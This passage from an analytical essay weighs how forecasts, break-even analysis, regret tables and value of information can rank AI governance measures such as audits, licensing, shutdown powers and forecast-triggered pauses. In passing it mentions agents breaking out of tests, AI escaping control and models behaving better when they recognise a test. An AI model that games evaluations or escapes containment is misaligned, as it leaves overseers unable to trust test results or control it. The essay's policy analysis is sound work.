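This formula measures what a panel believes about the connection, so errors the panel members share can distort it too. It also uses conditional forecasts, and an event can be an excellent warning of danger even if changing it would not reduce the danger. For example, a falling barometer warns of a storm, but adjusting the barometer would not prevent the storm.

A nearer outcome can stand in for catastrophic risk only if the measure reduces the risk solely by changing that outcome, and the connection between the outcome and the harm stays the same once the measure is in force. Suppose agents break out of tests ten times a year and each breakout has, on average, a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, so the annual risk is about 1%. If a new rule prevents half of the breakouts at random, the risk falls to about 0.5%. But if it prevents only five harmless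 ones, caused perhaps by a careless setting that any engineer would notice within minutes, the other five have an average chance of one in 500 and the risk is still about 1%. A forecaster who correctly predicted that breakouts would halve gets a good score in both cases.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale when most of the danger comes from something other than the main cause of incidents. If misconfigured tests produce 95% of incidents but only 5% of the catastrophic risk, a rule that eliminates 90% of those tests cuts incidents by about 86% but catastrophic risk by only 4.5%.

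Compliance is the easiest outcome to improve without making anyone safer, because a company can meet every deadline with a weak safety framework. Evaluation results measure the danger more directly, but developers can train a model on the kind of question a test contains, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. To address the second, they need some evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

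Nearer outcomes can also make a good measure look useless, as when a reporting law raises the number of known incidents. An emergency shutdown power might not prevent any breakouts, because it works by making each one less likely to end badly, and a count of breakouts would not measure that benefit. It would be better to ask forecasters how many minutes a developer would need to notice and stop a staged breakout, with and without the power in force.

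Critics of forecasting tournaments, led by the writer Nassim Taleb, object that small gains in accuracy on ordinary events are useless to somebody who misses the rare disaster. Tetlock and colleagues reply that ordinary events can be early warnings of disasters, and that people who set priorities among rare threats are already implicitly judging their probabilities. For AI measures, the reply is convincing when the forecasts concern whether flaws are detected and corrected. A forecaster who repeatedly predicts what auditors find and what companies fix has earned some trust on those questions. But that record is very little evidence about how often an undetected flaw kills people, so an organiser should ask for that number separately and not trust it because the forecaster scored well on detection and correction.

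## Ranking governance measures on uncertain estimates

A legislator choosing between two bills only needs to know which would lower the risk of a catastrophe more. That can be much easier to judge than exactly how much each would lower it. Two estimates can each be uncertain by a factor of fifty and still have a clear order, as long as the same unknowns make both uncertain.

### Overlapping ranges

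Compare the Illinois audits with a stricter version that also lets auditors query the model. Suppose that querying lets them find 30% more of the risk than they otherwise would. In the four-link audit chain, the Illinois audits lower the risk by 1% to 57% and the stricter ones by 1.4% to 74%. The ranges overlap almost completely. But coverage, compliance and correction are the same for both laws, so they cancel:

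(coverage × compliance × 1.3 × detection × correction) / (coverage × compliance × detection × correction) = 1.3

The stricter audits remove more risk whatever the true values are. The baseline risk also cancels out of the comparison, so people who disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on the ranking. But if the stricter audits are more expensive, whether they are worth the extra money depends on the baseline risk.

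When two measures act on different threats, their ranking depends on the relative size of those threats. Suppose audits remove 15% of the risk from AI systems that escape control, while screening synthetic DNA orders removes 40% of the risk from AI-assisted epidemics. Audits would prevent more catastrophes only if the first risk were at least 2.7 times the second. Estimates of epidemic risk alone differed by a factor of 200 across the middle half of the forecasters in the wet-lab study, so nobody can confidently say which measure would prevent more catastrophes.

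Most pairs of measures share some links and not others. Suppose the best estimate for one measure is twice that for another, and each could be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the measure with the higher estimate is actually better about 66% of the time. If 95% of the uncertainty comes from links that the two measures share, it is better 97% of the time. (Both figures assume that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve.) Analysts who simulate two measures should therefore draw one set of values for the shared links, apply both measures to it and record the difference. If they simulate each measure separately and compare the two ranges, they lose the information about shared errors that makes the ranking more reliable.

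### Break-even analysis

The better of two measures may still not be worth its cost. Break-even analysis asks how effective a measure would have to be to pay for itself:

required reduction = annual cost / (annual baseline risk × loss)

For a measure that costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the results are:

| Baseline risk per year | Expected loss per year | Required reduction |
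|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 10% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 100% |

If audits cost that much, they would need to reduce the risk by at least 10% at a baseline of 1%. The 15% estimate would pass, but not comfortably. Of the 81 combinations of low, middle and high values for the four links, 43 reach 10%, and the side effects considered earlier lowered the estimate to 7.5%, which would fail. At a baseline of 10%, even the most pessimistic combination just passes, while at 0.1% audits would have to eliminate the risk entirely. The choice of prior alone moved the estimated baseline from 0.96% to 17%, so the baseline could easily determine whether audits pass, whatever their estimated effect.

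The formula can also be used to find the level of risk at which the audits break even. With a 15% reduction, that is an annual risk of 0.67%. A legislator can then judge whether the risk is above or below this figure without having to name a probability.

The size of the loss is as debatable as the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at about $10 million, as American policymakers do. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

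It would be worth paying the 5% to remove the whole risk. If the spending removed only 15% of the risk, the same arithmetic would justify 0.75% of GDP a year. Jones says the result depends on how effective the spending is, which forecasters find hardest to estimate. In his fuller economic model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

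Some people would count human extinction as a far greater loss, because it would also prevent every future life. If the loss is infinite, the required reduction in risk is zero. Every measure that reduces the risk then passes, and the formula can't rank them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this problem for safety assessments of frontier AI and suggests a principle from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company following it keeps adding safeguards until the next one would be unreasonably burdensome for what it achieves. That avoids multiplying by infinity, but someone still has to judge how much risk the next safeguard would remove.

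### Measures that do tolerably in most futures

*Robust decision making* is a method for people who can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each measure against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and, if they can, change it to cope with them. They prefer a measure that performs acceptably in most futures to one that performs very well in the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the risk of planning for one future with Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

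For example, 38 of the 81 combinations for the audits fail the break-even test at a 1% baseline. Detection is low in 27 of those 38, and correction is low in ten of the other 11. Even without knowing how likely any combination is, a drafter can give auditors better access, require companies to act on the findings, and run the test again.

To compare several measures, analysts can calculate *regret*, the gap between a measure's result in a given future and the best result any available measure would have achieved in that future. The next table uses invented net benefits in billions of dollars a year, with the regret in brackets. Audits cost $1 billion, licensing costs $8 billion, and a shutdown power costs almost nothing until someone uses it.

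| | Careless developers | Secret race | Little danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 6 (4) | 1 (5) | −1 (1) | 5 |
| Licensing | 10 (0) | 3 (3) | −8 (8) | 8 |
| Shutdown power | 2 (8) | 6 (0) | 0 (0) | 8 |

Audits have the smallest maximum regret, though they aren't the best choice in any of the three futures. A planner who thought the futures equally likely and wanted the highest average would choose the shutdown power, which averages 2.7, compared with 2.0 for audits and 1.7 for licensing.

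The table contains no probabilities, but it depends on other judgements. If the planner leaves out the future with little danger, licensing has the smallest maximum regret. The same is true if the planner counts only the harm prevented and ignores the cost, because licensing then does best in the two dangerous futures and ties for best in the third. Adding an option can also change the ranking, even if that option is not chosen. A treaty worth 0, 12 and −10 in the three futures would have a maximum regret of 10, too high to be chosen under this rule. But it would raise the best result in the secret race, and regret is measured against the best result. The maximum regret for audits would then rise to 11, and the shutdown power would have the smallest, at 8.

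Mengesha and colleagues try to make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary. For each type of threat, they pick three yes/no features in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They want to avoid the problem in the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own library is skewed toward severe events, because they kept the most severe scenario when several fitted the same combination.

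They then ranked government capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios where a capability helps without backfiring, and another counts only the worst scenarios in which nothing could replace it. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that held up in a full study, a government could start work before deciding how much risk to accept. Some agreement is to be expected, though, because four of the five rules count a capability even if it is only moderately effective. Under the other rule, which requires the highest effectiveness rating, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system rose to first place with 32%.

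More scenarios don't necessarily solve the problem. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, describes a paper on European competition law with 486 possible combinations of variables. The paper's two researchers considered the variables one at a time, which misses effects that appear only in combination. Another team had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations, and used expert forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, which are only as reliable as those forecasts. Convergence Analysis also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so a planner has to decide which scenarios are likelier. Robust decision making can postpone the argument about probabilities and sometimes avoid it, but planners face it again when two measures fail in different futures.

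*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that wants to keep AI risk below a ceiling and still meet a development deadline, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The study tests rules for dividing computing power across ten versions of the safety technology. Moving computing power into safety research early lowers the risk most consistently. But if productivity could be as low as half the study's central estimate, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator that can rule out values below the central estimate can guarantee both by giving up 4.1% of the services that AI provides to customers over five years. If it can only rule out values below 0.69 on the study's scale, which is less than the central estimate, it has to give up 13%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable to that regulator,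 even if the probability of catastrophe remained as uncertain as before.

### Finding the questions worth answering

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative different questions about AI are. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events that shows how much each would raise or lower the estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters examined 13 of them in detail.

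The score for a question is its *value of information*, meaning how far the answer would move a person's forecast on average. If U is extinction and *c* is the nearer event, then

value = P(c) · D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D measures the distance between the new forecast *q* and the old forecast *p*, and is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The researchers divide the value by the largest one possible, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The same person gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or homes, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened. The formula gives a score of 25%, so learning whether this happens would remove about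 a quarter of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among later questions the ratio was 11, but this difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was about AI accidentally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, while the best platform question scored 0.28%.

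The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. The researchers chose most of the 13 questions because they had done well in a quick first round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity, and questions are often popular because they are fun to forecast. The panel was also so small that one person could decide the ranking. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first for 2030 with an average score of 3.55%, but the average would have been about 0.5% without one superforecaster's score of 25%. The researchers warn against putting much weight on the individual ratings.

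Information can change a forecast without changing a decision. News that doubles the estimated risk doesn't help a legislator who would have voted for the audits anyway. The table below shows how much it would be worth to learn the true value of each link before deciding on the $1 billion audits, assuming a 1% baseline and a $1 trillion loss. Links are varied one at a time, with the low, middle and high values equally likely.

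| Link | Net benefit per year if the link is low | Value of learning it first |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | −$622 million | $207 million a year |
| Correction | −$244 million | $81 million a year |
| Coverage | +$80 million | 0 |
| Compliance | +$176 million | 0 |

Audits pay for themselves even if coverage or compliance is low, so learning those values wouldn't change the decision. Learning that detection is low would change it. There is a one in three chance of that, and finding out first would then save $622 million. Given these estimates, a government could reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars planting flaws in test models to see what auditors find. A survey of compliance would be a waste of money if its only purpose were to inform the decision about audits.

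### Forecasts that trigger a pause

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a law that uses forecasts continuously, whereas most of this section has treated them as an input to one decision about a law. Existing safety policies often require new precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Abaluck thinks ability may be a poor measure of danger, or that tests may reveal it too late, and wants regulators to act on the forecast probability of harm instead.

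A government agency or its contractor would run a set of forecasting models, called evaluators, built on frontier models from different sources. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would separately forecast dangerous events over the next one, three, six and 12 months, assuming that the developer carried on with its plans. They would run on secure machines with no outgoing network connection, and produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

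Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They estimate the probability that a biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

If the probability crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause. People would carry out an extensive audit, and work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Developers that hid information would face fines, suspension or prosecution.

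The proposal addresses a problem, since most calls for a pause don't include an end point. But it doesn't set the threshold. Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action, and leaves the rest to later work. That level is very high, since at Jones's rate, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million a person, or more than ten years of economic output. Abaluck also suggests that when there are several risks, the headline figure might be the largest of them. Five independent risks of 9% each would then stay below a 10% threshold, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 38%.

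The ranking depends on whether the evaluators' probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In June, Abaluck wanted superforecasters to supplement the models until the models had caught up, and a month later several systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. That result doesn't show that the systems can judge the chance of a million deaths. Abaluck would therefore test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster.

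A forecaster with a good overall record could still greatly overestimate rare risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts before the perfect forecaster has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

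Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck affects their scores more than the difference in their accuracy does. If they answered the same questions, and the organiser scored only those they disagreed on, about 1,500 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. A regulator could find that many rare events among software faults and minor security alerts, and use them to catch an evaluator that exaggerates all small risks. The test wouldn't catch an evaluator that was accurate about software faults but wrong by a factor of a hundred about engineered pandemics.

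The forecasts with the greatest consequences would be the hardest to score. If an evaluator estimates a 12% risk and the regulator orders a pause, the release doesn't happen, so nobody learns whether the estimate was right. A cautious evaluator could stop one harmless project after another without ever getting a bad score.

Abaluck acknowledges that these conditional forecasts "do not reveal the right action", and that forecasts of each regulation's effects are more relevant to decisions. Officials can learn from a high forecast that something is wrong, but they would need another estimate to know whether a pause, an audit or a filter would help most.

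### Should such probabilities guide policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor would not use estimates of extinction risk to trigger any governance measure. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a trusted theory, or by personal judgement. Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but AI has no comparable theory. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

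In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%. The participants' written explanations contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anybody might offer.

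They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, especially when the costs fall unevenly, as they would if it banned the open release of powerful models. An official who can say only that a panel's median was 3% hasn't given such a reason. This seems right, and it applies to many of the numbers in AI policy debates. The argument is weaker against a forecast with explicit steps, such as the audit chain, because a critic can see which number to dispute.

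Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and because scoring rules penalize a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%, even though they see a 50% chance that the risk is a hundred times smaller. Break-even analysis should still use 1%, because the expected loss depends on the average.

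Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. She worked at Metaculus and had been one of the researchers on the conditional trees, so she has a professional interest in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Under the break-even formula, anyone who accepts the 15% estimate and the $1 trillion loss, but rejects the $1 billion audits as too expensive, is treating the annual risk as below 0.67%, and others can't question that estimate if it is never stated.

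Stating estimates as numbers makes contradictions easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off American electricity for a day at 1%. After such an attack, that person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies an original estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated one. The mistake is visible only because Hickman used numbers, although a critic could call it proof that people make such numbers up. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to check for the same error and ask people to revise their answers.

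Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Rules that protect AI companies against ordinary theft and hacking would probably qualify. As a general test, however, this standard uses only the "little danger" column of the regret table. It would rule out the audits because they lose $1 billion there, however much they save in the other two futures, and would rule out most fire insurance for the same reason. Their objection is much stronger against a ban on open models, which imposes large and certain costs and is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. It has almost no force against choosing the stricter of two equally expensive audits, since that choice is the same whether the annual risk is 10% or one in a million.
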